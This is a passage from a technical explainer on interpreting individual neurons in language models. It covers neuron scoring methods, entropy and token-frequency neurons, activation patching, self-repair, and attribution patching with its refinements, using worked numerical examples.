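They compared this score with seven others that also need only a forward pass, using questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. There were 1,350 sentences for GPT-2 large and 3,141 for Llama-7B, a gated model from 2023. For each sentence, they zeroed the ten MLP neurons with the highest scores and measured how probable the correct answer still was:

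| Score used to choose the ten neurons | GPT-2 large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Increase in log probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Increase in probability | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Log probability from the neuron's vector alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Size of activation ÷ answer's rank in the token list | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| 1 ÷ answer's rank in the token list | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| Length of output vector | 7.1% | 21.3% |
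| Size of activation × length of output vector | 8.1% | 22.6% |
| Size of activation | 8.6% | 22.9% |

The new score performs best, but only slightly better than the next two. Whether a score depends on the answer token makes a much larger difference. Removing the ten most active neurons made the correct answer slightly *more* likely, so a large activation is poor evidence that a neuron supports a particular prediction.

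The choice between probability and log probability has more effect on which layers the selected neurons are in. In Llama-7B, selecting by increase in probability found neurons only from layer 23 onwards, while selecting by increase in log probability also found some from layer 17. Yu and Ananiadou explain this by moving in small steps from the initial embedding to the final vector. Log probability rose steadily over the first two-thirds of the way, but most of the rise in probability came in the last third. Log probability is a poor measure for confident predictions because it saturates, but this should matter less here, since the answers had an average probability of only 21.5%.

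Yu and Ananiadou call high-scoring neurons "value neurons" because these neurons add information about the answer directly. They look separately for "query neurons", which help activate value neurons and may contain nothing recognisable about the answer. A query neuron's score is the dot product of its output vector with the value neuron's input vector. A high score means the query neuron pushes the residual stream in the direction the value neuron responds to. One dot product can only be a rough guide, because it leaves out the nonlinear function and a gated neuron has two input vectors.

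They applied both scores to coordinates inside attention heads as well as to MLP neurons. Zeroing 200 value neurons in attention and 100 in the MLP blocks reduced the probability of the correct answer by more than 99% in both models, while zeroing the same number of random neurons reduced it by 0.14%. Zeroing 1,000 query neurons in the shallower MLP blocks reduced it by 95%, compared with 1.1% for random ones. Random neurons are a weak comparison because many of them are barely active on a given prompt. The experiment with ten neurons is more convincing in this respect because it also included the most active neurons as a comparison.

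The token lists of value neurons are much easier to interpret than those of query neurons. One value neuron in GPT-2 large has Chile, Nicaragua, Finland and Ireland at the top of its list, and most of the value neurons that recurred across sentences were related to the predicted tokens. Few query neurons had lists that made sense. A search that relies on recognisable token lists will therefore tend to find neurons involved in the last step of a computation and miss those involved in earlier steps.

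### Entropy neurons

In the last layer of a GPT-2 medium model, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with some of the largest weights in the network and almost no effect on any logit. This was odd because weight decay penalises large weights during training, so the weights of a neuron that did nothing should have shrunk. There was also no later block it could act through. They proposed that it works through the final normalisation by making s larger, and called it an entropy neuron, after the standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is.

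For example, suppose s is 1.5 and the logit difference between " an" and " a" is 3.0. The mean square of the final vector's coordinates is then 1.5², or 2.25. An entropy neuron adds a vector with a mean square of 1.75 that is perpendicular to the rest of the stream and to all the unembedding columns. This raises the total mean square to 4.0 and s to 2.0. Every logit shrinks to 1.5 / 2.0 = 75% of its former size, so the logit difference falls to 2.25. The odds of " an" over " a" drop from about 20 to 1 to about 9.5 to 1, while the order of the tokens stays the same. The neuron has reduced the logit difference by 0.75, but its contribution under direct logit attribution is zero.

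This requires directions in the residual stream that the unembedding maps almost to zero. Stolfo and colleagues looked for them by applying singular value decomposition to GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix. The method breaks a matrix into perpendicular directions and measures how much the matrix scales each one. For roughly a dozen of the 768 directions, the scaling factor was close to zero. The output vectors of the six entropy neurons they studied lay almost entirely within the subspace spanned by these directions, which they call an effective null space.

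To show that the normalisation carries the effect, they replaced each neuron's activation with its mean and measured the absolute change in loss over 25,600 tokens. They did this once with the normalisation recalculated (the total effect) and once with its divisor frozen at the original value (the direct effect). The share that depends on the normalisation is then

1 − direct effect / total effect

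The direct and total effects were about the same for the random neurons but differed substantially for the entropy neurons. For some entropy neurons, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. In Llama 2 7B, removing them changed the entropy of the output but rarely the top token.

Baroni and colleagues' models without normalisation provide an independent test. Ablating any of the three strongest entropy neurons increased the loss in ordinary GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without normalisation. That version was also overconfident, with an average output entropy of 2.53 rather than 2.86, although the researchers think that losing the effect of these neurons is probably not the only cause.

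Entropy neurons usually seem to act as a hedge. One in GPT-2 Small slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when it is confidently wrong. For example, it was active when the model expected "Mes" to continue as "Mesotherapy" but the writer had misspelled the word. It is also active when a text repeats itself, which normally makes the model very sure of the next token. On repeated sequences of 100 tokens, capping the neuron's activation at its earlier average cut the entropy by up to 70%. The activation fell when Stolfo and colleagues disabled the attention heads that detect repetition.

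Neurons that preserve the ranking of tokens matter little when explaining why the model chose Austin over Houston, but they are needed to explain why it was 95% sure. Any method that freezes the final divisor will miss them.

### Token-frequency neurons

When a model is unsure, its output moves towards the token frequencies in its training text, where common words such as " the" rank near the top. Stolfo and colleagues found last-layer neurons in Pythia 410M that control this movement by raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. They isolated the effect in a similar way, by ablating the neuron, restoring the logits' original component along the frequency direction, and measuring how much of the change in loss remained. For five such neurons, restoring this component removed a substantial part of the change.

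These neurons do act directly on the logits, but the top of the token list is misleading. One of the five suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, so its top ten would look like obscure fragments. Only comparing the whole list with token frequencies shows the pattern. This neuron also brings the output *closer* to the overall token frequencies, apparently because the model otherwise overpredicts common tokens.

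### Gated and larger models

Researchers first found most of these groups of neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia, which have no gates. Gated models also have prediction and suppression neurons. Gerstner and Schütze found clear examples in the last layers of OLMo-7B, including neurons for "review", "well" and "there", although they deliberately picked neurons that would be easy to interpret. Across 12 gated models, neurons that subtract the same direction they detect appeared mainly in the last few layers, but in GPT-2 they were mainly in earlier layers.

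High kurtosis still seems to be a useful sign that a neuron has one clear subject. Avrahamy and colleagues compared random neurons with neurons from the same layers that earlier work had tied to single concepts. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random ones in Llama 2 7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

For neurons with lower kurtosis, a method called ROTATE tries to split the output vector into parts. It searches for a direction that has high kurtosis across the vocabulary but stays close to the original vector, then masks the tokens responsible and searches again, 50 times in all. A test of these parts in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B gave the model a neuron's output vector in place of a word and prompted it to repeat the word. Removing one part made that part's tokens 87–90% less frequent in the replies, while removing a different part made them somewhat more frequent. One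 neuron's token list can evidently mix several subjects that are separable in the weights. However, the test shows only what the model can decode from the vector in isolation, and a neuron that is active on a real prompt adds all the parts at once.

Entropy neurons generalise less well across models. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) searched the last layer of several models for neurons that had little effect on the logits and whose output vectors lay mostly in the effective null space. They found some in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, but those in Llama 3 8B had smaller weights than other neurons. The original definition included large weights, and a small vector needs a large activation to change the normalisation much. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined learned features in the same kind of subspace and found that some changed the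 output's entropy through the normalisation while others had a negligible effect, so geometry alone was not enough to predict a feature's effect on entropy.

Tighidet and colleagues also tested whether these neurons suppress copying. Each prompt contains a false statement, such as that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, and then repeats the beginning of the sentence for the model to complete. In Phi-1.5, ablating 12 neurons left 99.5% of the answers that came from the model's own knowledge unchanged. Among answers that had matched neither the prompt nor that knowledge, 2.5% switched to the prompt's falsehood, compared with 0.3% after ablating random neurons. In Llama 3 8B, ablating the neurons switched 6.2% of such answers to the falsehood. The neurons therefore appear to suppress copying, but they determine the answer on only a small share of prompts.

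These neurons also don't seem to explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) selected the ten strongest candidates in each model by weight size and logit variance, and found that the base and post-trained versions shared most of them, with very similar weights. The neurons could still differ in how active they are, which can't be detected from output weights.

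## Changing a neuron's activation and measuring what follows

Output weights are no guide to what a neuron does through later blocks. To measure that, a researcher has to change the neuron's activation and let the rest of the model respond. The standard experiment is activation patching, which takes its replacement values from a second prompt:

1. Choose an original prompt, a counterfactual prompt with the same number of tokens, and an output measure.
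2. Run the model on one of the prompts and store its activations.
3. Run it on the other prompt, but overwrite one node's activation with the stored value.
4. Recompute everything after that node.
5. Compare the output measure with its value in the two unpatched runs.

Suppose the logit difference is 2.0 on the original prompt and −2.0 on the counterfactual one. Copying one neuron's original activation into the counterfactual run raises the difference from −2.0 to −1.0. With m as the output measure,

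share recovered = [m(patched) − m(counterfactual)] / [m(original) − m(counterfactual)] = 1.0 / 4.0 = 25%

### Restoring an answer and breaking it

The stored values can come from either prompt. Putting an original activation into the counterfactual run is called denoising, and it tests whether that activation is enough to bring the answer back. Noising puts a counterfactual activation into the original run and tests whether the answer depends on what was there. If neurons' effects simply added up, the two would agree. Heimersheim and Nanda show that they can give opposite results when a later unit C combines signals from two earlier ones, A and B:

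| How C works | Denoising A alone | Noising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both A and B | No change, because B still has its counterfactual value | The answer breaks |
| Needs either A or B | The answer returns | No change, because B still has its original value |

They illustrate the first row with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by promoting "Prize". The counterfactual prompt consists of random words. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, since its original activation already reflects both words. Denoising the head alone has no effect, because the word at the position of "Peace" is still random. Noising either one stops the circuit from producing "Prize". Denoising therefore tends to miss the early steps of a computation. Noising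 tends to miss components that others can substitute for.

### The " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large

One of the clearest single-neuron results involves whether GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 36 layers, predicts " an" or " a". The prompt is "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...". The first sentence makes an article more likely as the next token. The model gives " an" a probability of 64%. Changing "apple" to "lemon" makes it predict " a" instead.

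When whole blocks are denoised in the lemon run, two MLP blocks stand out, in layers 0 and 31 (counting from 0). The layer 0 block matters for nearly everything GPT-2 does, so its effect here is poor evidence that it has a specific role in choosing articles. The logit lens also points to the layer 31 block, because the gap between the " an" and " a" logits jumps right after it. Information about the apple seems to reach the final position through the attention block in layer 26.

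The next step is to patch the neurons of layer 31 one at a time. Patching neuron 892 alone recovers 50% of the logit difference, while patching the whole block recovers 49%, so the other 5,119 neurons have almost no net effect on this pair of prompts. Searching this way takes a few thousand forward passes, whereas patching every neuron in the model at the final position would take 184,320. However, the shortcut can miss important neurons whose effects cancel out within a block, because the block would look unimportant and nobody would search it.

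The neuron's output vector has a larger dot product with " an" than with any other token, and "An" and " An" also rank near the top. No other neuron in the model favours " an" as strongly. Across about 10 million tokens of ordinary text, " an" is the top prediction more often as the neuron's activation rises, and at the highest activations it always is.

The relationship is noisy at lower activations, possibly because several other neurons also promote " an". Such a clean result is not typical. For example, a neuron in layer 28 strongly promotes " though", but its activation is a poor guide to when the model predicts " though" because the neuron also promotes " however".

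The patching result comes from one pair of prompts, and half of the logit difference remains unexplained. Finding a suitable prompt was difficult because the model underpredicts " an", which was its top prediction only 1,500 times in text where it occurred 12,000 times. Identifying the neuron also doesn't explain how the model chooses an article before it has produced the noun.

Later work on other models suggests that the noun is already represented at that point. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen 3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". They studied learned features instead of neurons and found that features for "accountant" were active before the 14-billion-parameter model produced " an". Setting such features to zero made the correct article less likely, but almost only when that article was " an". The effect was much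 weaker when they froze the other features, so the noun features act largely through intermediate features that promote the article. Neuron 892 may also promote the article near the end of such a path.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, found one direction in the token embeddings of three small models that separates words starting with a vowel sound from words starting with a consonant sound. It correctly classified nearly all words whose first letter is misleading, such as "hour" and "university". They then invented tokens that differed only along this direction and asked the models to translate sentences containing them. Moving a token along the direction switched the models' preference between "a" and "an", so the models were not just recalling which article goes with each familiar noun.

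### How far the output follows one activation

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, shifted activations gradually, whereas patching tests a single replacement value. They studied two versions of BERT, which fills in missing words, and five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. On factual prompts that the model answered correctly, they changed the activations of random neurons by up to 10 in either direction, in steps of 0.2, and recorded the probability of the correct answer.

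A neuron counted as linear if shifts in its activation within ±2 correlated with the change in the answer's probability at 0.95 or higher, ignoring the sign. Between 92% and 97% of the neurons met this threshold in six models, and 65% did in Qwen2.5 7B. The slope of the line relating the shift to the change in probability is called the neuron empirical gradient. About as many neurons lowered the probability of the answer as raised it.

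The relationship weakened with larger shifts and when many neurons moved together. In both models tested, the change predicted from the slopes still had a correlation of at least 0.7 with the actual change for 4,096 neurons and shifts of up to 0.5.

Zhao and colleagues point out that any smooth function looks straight over a short enough range, and a random neuron has so little influence that ±2 is a short range. A straight line should fail first for the neurons that matter most to a prediction. The toy neuron adds 0.6 logits per unit of activation. If " an" and " a" start at 50% each, raising its activation by 2 adds 27 percentage points to the probability of " an", the next 2 add 15, and the next 2 add only 6.

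The signs of the slopes also need careful interpretation. If the lines are just local approximations, each slope should match the ordinary gradient at the neuron's actual activation. In BERT, most slopes had the opposite sign from the gradient, and the two matched almost perfectly only after the researchers multiplied the gradient by the sign of the activation. A positive shift may have moved activations away from zero rather than always upwards.

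Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied neurons with much more influence. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, swapping the activations of one or two neurons between the paired statements reduced the margin in favour of the right verdict by 53% to 57%. Swapping every activation would reverse the margin, a fall of 200%, so on the scale used for the " an" neuron, these neurons account for 26% to 28% of the total effect. That is still a large share for one or two neurons, but smaller than the paper's figure of more than half.

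They also put every replacement value v on a common scale, the dose. Let a be the neuron's activation on the prompt, a′ its activation on the partner prompt, and m the midpoint between the two:

dose = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

The dose is +1 at the original activation, −1 at the activation on the partner statement, and 0 midway between them. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3.0 on a true statement and 1.0 on its false partner. The midpoint is 2.0 and one unit of dose is a change of 1.0, so zero ablation on the true statement has a dose of −2, which goes beyond a complete swap. If the activations are 2.2 and 1.8, the midpoint is still 2.0 but one unit of dose is only 0.2, so the dose is −10. Both interventions set the activation to zero, but the second is five times as strong relative to the difference between the neuron's activations on the two statements.

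### Neurons that stop repetition loops

Researchers can also make a change permanent by editing the neuron's output vector. Multiplying the vector by −1 has the same effect as reversing the sign of the activation at every token. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses such edits on Google's Gemma 4 models, which sometimes start repeating themselves when asked for long factual lists. In one list of constellations, the first 47 entries were mostly right and the remaining 41 were all Volans.

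In E2B, the smallest of the four models, 13 of 128 outputs contained loops. Three neurons in layer 10 seemed to promote looping the most. Zeroing all three reduced the number of looping outputs to four, but reversing just one of them reduced it to zero. Zeroing a neuron only removes its support for the loop, while reversing it also counteracts support from elsewhere, so reversal can stop a loop that the neuron didn't cause alone.

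The researchers had chosen this neuron using the same 128 outputs. On 96 new outputs, changing its activation reduced loops only from six to four, resolving five and introducing three. The number of outputs that ended naturally fell from 90 to 81, and the worst benchmark result on the original tests fell by 2.6 percentage points.

Other edits did better on new outputs. The researchers compared each with five random edits of the same size, in the same layers:

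| Model | Edit | Loops in 96 new outputs | Fewer loops than all five random edits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Reverse one neuron, amplify another | 6 → 1 | Only with the reasoning mode off |
| E4B | Zero 3 neurons | 18 → 2 | Yes |
| 31B | Zero 1,062 neurons | 13 → 3 | Only with the reasoning mode on |
| 26B | Remove 3 of 3,840 experts | 9 → 6 | No |

The two-neuron edit also made E2B's answers less complete, lowering the share of required list items they included from 80% to 70%. When the two larger models could write longer outputs, they often made endless attempts to correct themselves instead of repeating the same text exactly. An edit that stops a model from repeating a wrong constellation can't supply the correct answer.

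It is also doubtful that these neurons are the only set that could be called loop neurons. Lazaridis and colleagues scored neurons on several looping outputs for the same prompt, and the rankings from different outputs had an average correlation of only 0.06 in E4B and 0.12 in 31B. The scores helped find candidates, but only tests on complete outputs could show which edits worked.

### Self-repair

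When someone ablates an important component, later components often change in ways that partly make up for the loss. This is called self-repair, and it makes the total effect smaller than the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the ablated component's direct effect

For the toy neuron and the later one that opposes it, the total effect was −0.7 and the direct effect was −1.2, so the self-repair was −0.7 − (−1.2) = 0.5. Someone who measured only the total effect would estimate the toy neuron's direct contribution at little more than half its actual size.

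McGrath and colleagues found strong self-repair when they replaced the outputs of whole attention layers in Chinchilla 7B. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks that normally lower the logit of the top token also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits. The response tracked the ablated layer's direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where the direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the response. The model repaired itself even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of the network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected of causing self-repair.

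Rushing and Nanda found that models in several families also compensate for the removal of single attention heads on ordinary text. The amount of this repair varied widely from token to token, and the correct token's logit sometimes rose after an ablation. Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the final vector, so normalisation scales up the remaining contributions. This made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, though Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as only a rough indication.

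Much of the rest came from a few neurons that normally oppose the head. In Llama 7B, the most important of these made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons that did this varied with the text. In Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

Larger models may repair themselves less. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used sentences like the one about John and Mary and ablated the heads that retrieve the correct name until their direct contribution had fallen by 0.5 logits. The logit difference fell by 0.38 in Pythia 12B but rose by 0.05 in Pythia 410M, where the rest of the model more than compensated for the ablation. One reason is that heads in the smaller model normally suppress the retrieved name by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model,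 so the smaller model has more suppression to release. However, this is one narrow task, and Chinchilla 7B showed strong repair on another.

Self-repair often doesn't require anything to switch on after the damage. If a later neuron always subtracts 0.4 for every 1.0 that an earlier one adds, ablating the earlier neuron removes the subtraction too. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this explains self-repair in general. They tracked 81 later units, some of them inside attention heads, while varying the dose given to their influential neurons. The contributions of 68 units changed roughly in a straight line between doses of +1 and −1, and 52 of these moved in the opposite direction to the influential neurons. If a backup had switched on only after the signal was lost, its contribution should have stayed flat and then risen.

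That is good evidence for the true-or-false task, but the researchers had chosen the units because their token lists contained words about truth or falsehood. Researchers don't yet know whether all self-repair works this way.

Similar opposition is common in unaltered models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's vector tended to partly reverse the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 means unrelated directions and −1 exact opposites). When they scaled up a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly.

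### Measuring a neuron's part despite self-repair

The simplest remedy is to also report the neuron's direct effect, which later components cannot change. But the direct effect excludes any useful effect the neuron has through those components.

Another option is to ablate the component and hold only the responding components at their original outputs. Gupta and colleagues did this after removing about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. In Pythia 410M, the ablation alone slightly improved the logit difference, but holding both the backup heads and the suppressing heads fixed produced a loss of 0.73. In Pythia 12B, holding them fixed increased the loss from 0.58 to 1.02, more than the 0.85 removed directly. Frozen components can evidently add to the loss, perhaps because they still respond to a signal that is no longer there.

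Joint ablation, which removes several neurons at once, is the natural test for neurons that can substitute for one another. Choosing which neurons to remove together is difficult because Llama 3.1 8B has about 105 billion possible pairs at a single token position.

Rushing and Nanda also recommend freezing the normalisation or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the final vector most. They are not very concerned about self-repair when the aim is only to find important components, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest. A neuron that loses 70% of a large effect can still stand out. Self-repair is a bigger problem for borderline neurons and for claims about exactly how much a neuron contributes.

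### The cost of patching every neuron

Patching takes one forward pass per node per pair of prompts. For a 20-token prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, patching every node takes about 9.2 million passes. Averaging over 300 pairs, as in the subject-verb agreement tests, brings the total to about 2.8 billion. Kramár and colleagues therefore use gradients to estimate every node's effect first, then patch only the nodes with the largest estimates.

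## Ranking every neuron at once with gradients

During training, backpropagation works backwards through the model from the loss to quickly compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight. It can also start from a logit difference and compute its gradient with respect to every activation. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses these gradients to estimate the results of activation patching for every node at once.

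### A straight-line estimate of patching

Write m(a) for the output measure as a function of one node's activation a, with everything after the node recomputed. Activation patching measures m(a′) − m(a), where a′ is the activation on the counterfactual prompt. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the curve with its tangent at a:

m(a′) − m(a) ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

The right-hand side is the attribution patching estimate. Three runs of the model supply everything it needs:

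1. Run the model on the original prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and store every activation.
3. Run a backward pass from the output measure on the original prompt and store the gradient at every node.

The gradient includes every path from the neuron to the output, so the result estimates the total effect. The toy neuron directly adds 0.6 logits per unit of activation. If the later neuron that opposes it responds in proportion to its activation, the later neuron subtracts 0.25 logits per unit, which leaves a gradient of 0.35. Patching changes the activation from 2.0 on the original prompt to 1.8 on the counterfactual one, so the estimated effect is −0.2 × 0.35 = −0.07 logits.

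A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the ranking takes about as much as four forward passes. For a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda calculates that this is 30,000 times faster than patching every attention head. By the same calculation, it is nearly 8 million times faster than patching every neuron, because the model has 256 times as many neurons as attention heads.

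Nanda's version instead takes the gradient on the counterfactual prompt and estimates the effect of denoising. The two versions use slopes at different points on the curve, so their estimates for the same neuron can differ. When Kramár and colleagues ranked attention components on the task about John and Mary, their estimates matched real patching notably less well for denoising than for noising, which the researchers could not satisfactorily explain.

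A linear approximation is most accurate for small changes, so it suits single neurons, which usually change the model less than an attention head does. Nanda found the approximation decent for the outputs of attention heads and bad for the whole residual stream. Kramár and colleagues recommend using the neuron's activation after the nonlinearity. Patching before or after the nonlinearity has the same effect on the model's output, but the output is closer to a linear function of the activation after it.

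With many pairs of prompts, they average the absolute values of the estimates. Otherwise, a neuron that raises the output measure by 0.4 on half of the pairs and lowers it by 0.4 on the other half would score zero.

### Saturation

Suppose the output is min(n, 1), where n is a neuron's activation, because some later part of the model stops responding once n reaches 1. The activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one. Patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1 in size. But the curve is flat at n = 3, so the gradient is 0 and the estimate is 3 × 0 = 0, which would put the neuron at the bottom of the ranking even though it accounts for the entire output.

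Starting from the counterfactual prompt gives a different error. The slope at n = 0 is 1, so the estimate is 3, which is three times too large. This error does less harm because anyone who then patches the highest-ranked neurons will discover it.

The softmax in attention is a common cause of saturation. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small change to the scores barely changes the weights, although a large change could shift the weight to another token. In Pythia-12B, many of the important components that the gradient missed were queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its attention weights. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and using the gradient only for the computation after that. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. The fix doesn't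 correct the estimate for a neuron in an earlier layer that acts through a saturated head, because that neuron's gradient still passes through the flat part of the softmax.

### Cancellation

Small errors in the gradient's estimates can also matter when a neuron's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. For example, a neuron might have a direct effect of +5.0 and an indirect effect of −4.9 through later blocks. Its total effect is 0.1, which could still place it near the top of a list of millions. The gradient estimates the direct effect well because that path is close to linear. But the indirect path runs through attention and MLP blocks, and if the gradient overstates that effect by 2%, giving −4.998, the estimated total is 0.002, which is fifty times too small.

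Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer. Each time, it blocks the gradient that flows through what one layer adds to the residual stream. With L layers, and E₁ to E_L as the resulting estimates,

score = (|E₁| + |E₂| + … + |E_L|) / (L − 1)

Pythia-12B has 36 layers. If the neuron's whole indirect effect goes through one later layer, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 5.0. Blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and each of the other 34 passes gives 0.002 as before. The score is (5.0 + 0 + 0.068) / 35 = 0.145, which is much closer to the true 0.1. The formula divides by L − 1 because the pass that blocks the neuron's own layer always gives zero, so a neuron with only a direct effect keeps its original estimate.

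GradDrop was tested on the prompt "City: Barcelona, Country:", with Beijing as the counterfactual. It greatly improved the ranking of three important neurons that the ordinary gradient had missed. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, while the median ratio among nodes with any direct effect was 0.77. Cancellation between direct and indirect effects would produce such high ratios. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect paths.

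GradDrop and the attention fix make up the method AtP*. Reusing intermediate results roughly halves the computation GradDrop needs, but it still takes the equivalent of about 18 full backward passes in a 36-layer model.

### Checking the top of the list and bounding the rest

Neither fix makes the ranking reliable enough to use alone. Patching the nodes with the largest estimates, which Kramár and colleagues call verification, removes neurons with inflated estimates, but it misses important neurons ranked too low to be patched.

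To limit that risk, they patch random subsets of the remaining nodes. Each node has a small chance, such as 1%, of being in a subset. In each trial, they measure how much patching the whole subset changes the output. After many trials, they can estimate a node's own effect by comparing the trials that include it with those that don't. If the average effect is 0.62 in trials that include a neuron and 0.60 in trials that leave it out, the neuron's own effect is probably about 0.02.

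Welch's t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, turns these differences into a bound. For a given threshold, such as 0.05, the test checks whether the data rule out an effect that large for every remaining node. The lowest threshold that passes at 99% confidence is an upper limit on the effect of any neuron the ranking missed. Because every trial provides information about every node, running the test over a set of prompt pairs took far less compute than patching the top 1,024 nodes on each pair.

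The test assumes that neurons' effects are roughly additive. If pairs of nodes interact, the estimate for a neuron is off by the inclusion probability times the sum of its interactions, so using small subsets reduces the error. But the bound applies only to a neuron's individual effect. Two neurons that can each replace the other will rarely be in the same small subset, so both may appear to do nothing.

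### What the Pythia tests found

Kramár and colleagues compared ranking methods by how many forward passes they needed to find and verify the neurons with the largest true effects. Most of the alternatives to gradients patched neurons in groups and then searched inside the groups that mattered. Several of these beat patching neurons one by one in random order, but attribution patching did much better than all of them in Pythia-12B, and AtP* improved on it. On the Barcelona prompt, finding 90% of the top neurons was easier than finding all of them, because a small minority had misleadingly low estimates.

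Carefully matched prompts could have made the task unusually easy, but gradient rankings were only somewhat less effective on two unrelated passages of text.

Another test again used "a" and "an". Each prompt gave the model one example of each article, such as asking someone to pick up a pear and then an orange, before asking for a third object. Small models did poorly without these examples. The test paired ten objects that take "a", including a boat and a drum, with ten that take "an", including an apple and an umbrella, for a total of 100 prompt pairs. Attribution patching again worked well, but GradDrop helped less. Cancellation tends to depend on the pair of prompts, so a neuron underestimated on one pair can still have a large estimate on another. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend AtP* for a single pair and ordinary attribution patching for ranking neurons over many pairs.

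Averaging can also hide neurons that matter on only a few pairs. A neuron that responds only to umbrellas may determine the article on ten of the 100 pairs and still have a low average effect. This problem affects real patching as much as the gradient estimate.

### How large the errors are

These tests compared rankings and provide no evidence on whether the estimated sizes were right. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied the errors themselves. The first term that the straight line leaves out is

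½ × (a′ − a)² × ∂²m/∂a²

The second derivative measures how sharply the output curve bends. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than that of the patched neuron's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature produced errors of more than 750%, worse than no correction. Most of the error evidently comes from how later parts of the model respond.

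Zhang and Wang divide the size of the missing term by the size of the estimate to get a reliability score. If the estimate is 0.20 and the missing term is −0.15, the score is 0.75 and the corrected estimate is 0.05. They propose ranking all components with gradients, then correcting only those with high scores. A version that splits the change into five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B.

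For single neurons, patching is often simpler than the correction. The correction takes a forward pass and two backward passes for each component, while patching takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer. The correction also fails in the saturated example, because the curve's slope and curvature are both zero at n = 3.

A few exact measurements can also improve the estimates for unpatched neurons. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that many of the errors on a given prompt have the same sign. They group a layer's neurons by estimated effect, patch a few from each group, and add the median error to the estimate of every unpatched neuron. They use the remaining compute to patch the top-ranked neurons. With 256 patches per layer in Gemma 2 9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same compute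 only to patch top-ranked neurons.

This is more useful for estimating sizes than for finding neurons, because adding the same number to every unpatched estimate doesn't change their order unless they are ranked by absolute value.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by measuring the slope at many points instead of one:

score = (a − a′) × average of ∂m/∂a between a′ and a

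The score now uses the original value minus the counterfactual one, so a positive score means the original activation supports the output. In the saturated example, the slope is 1 as n rises from 0 to 1, then 0 as n rises from 1 to 3. The average slope is 1/3, so the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is correct.

When only one neuron is moved, this always equals the patching effect, because adding up a curve's slopes gives its total change. In practice, people use a limited number of steps. With ten evenly spaced points from 0.3 to 3.0, three fall on the sloping part, so the score is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9.

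Integrated gradients with ten backward passes is wasteful for a single neuron, because patching that neuron takes only one forward pass. The method saves compute only when many neurons move together, and then it measures something different from patching each neuron alone. Suppose the output is min(n₁ + n₂, 1), and both activations are 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one. Patching either neuron alone changes nothing, since the other is enough to keep the output at 1. If both move together from their counterfactual values to their original ones, the slope with respect to each neuron is 1 for the first sixth of the path and 0 afterward, so each neuron scores 3 × 1/6 = 0.5. Integrated gradients therefore divides the joint effect of 1 equally between the two neurons.

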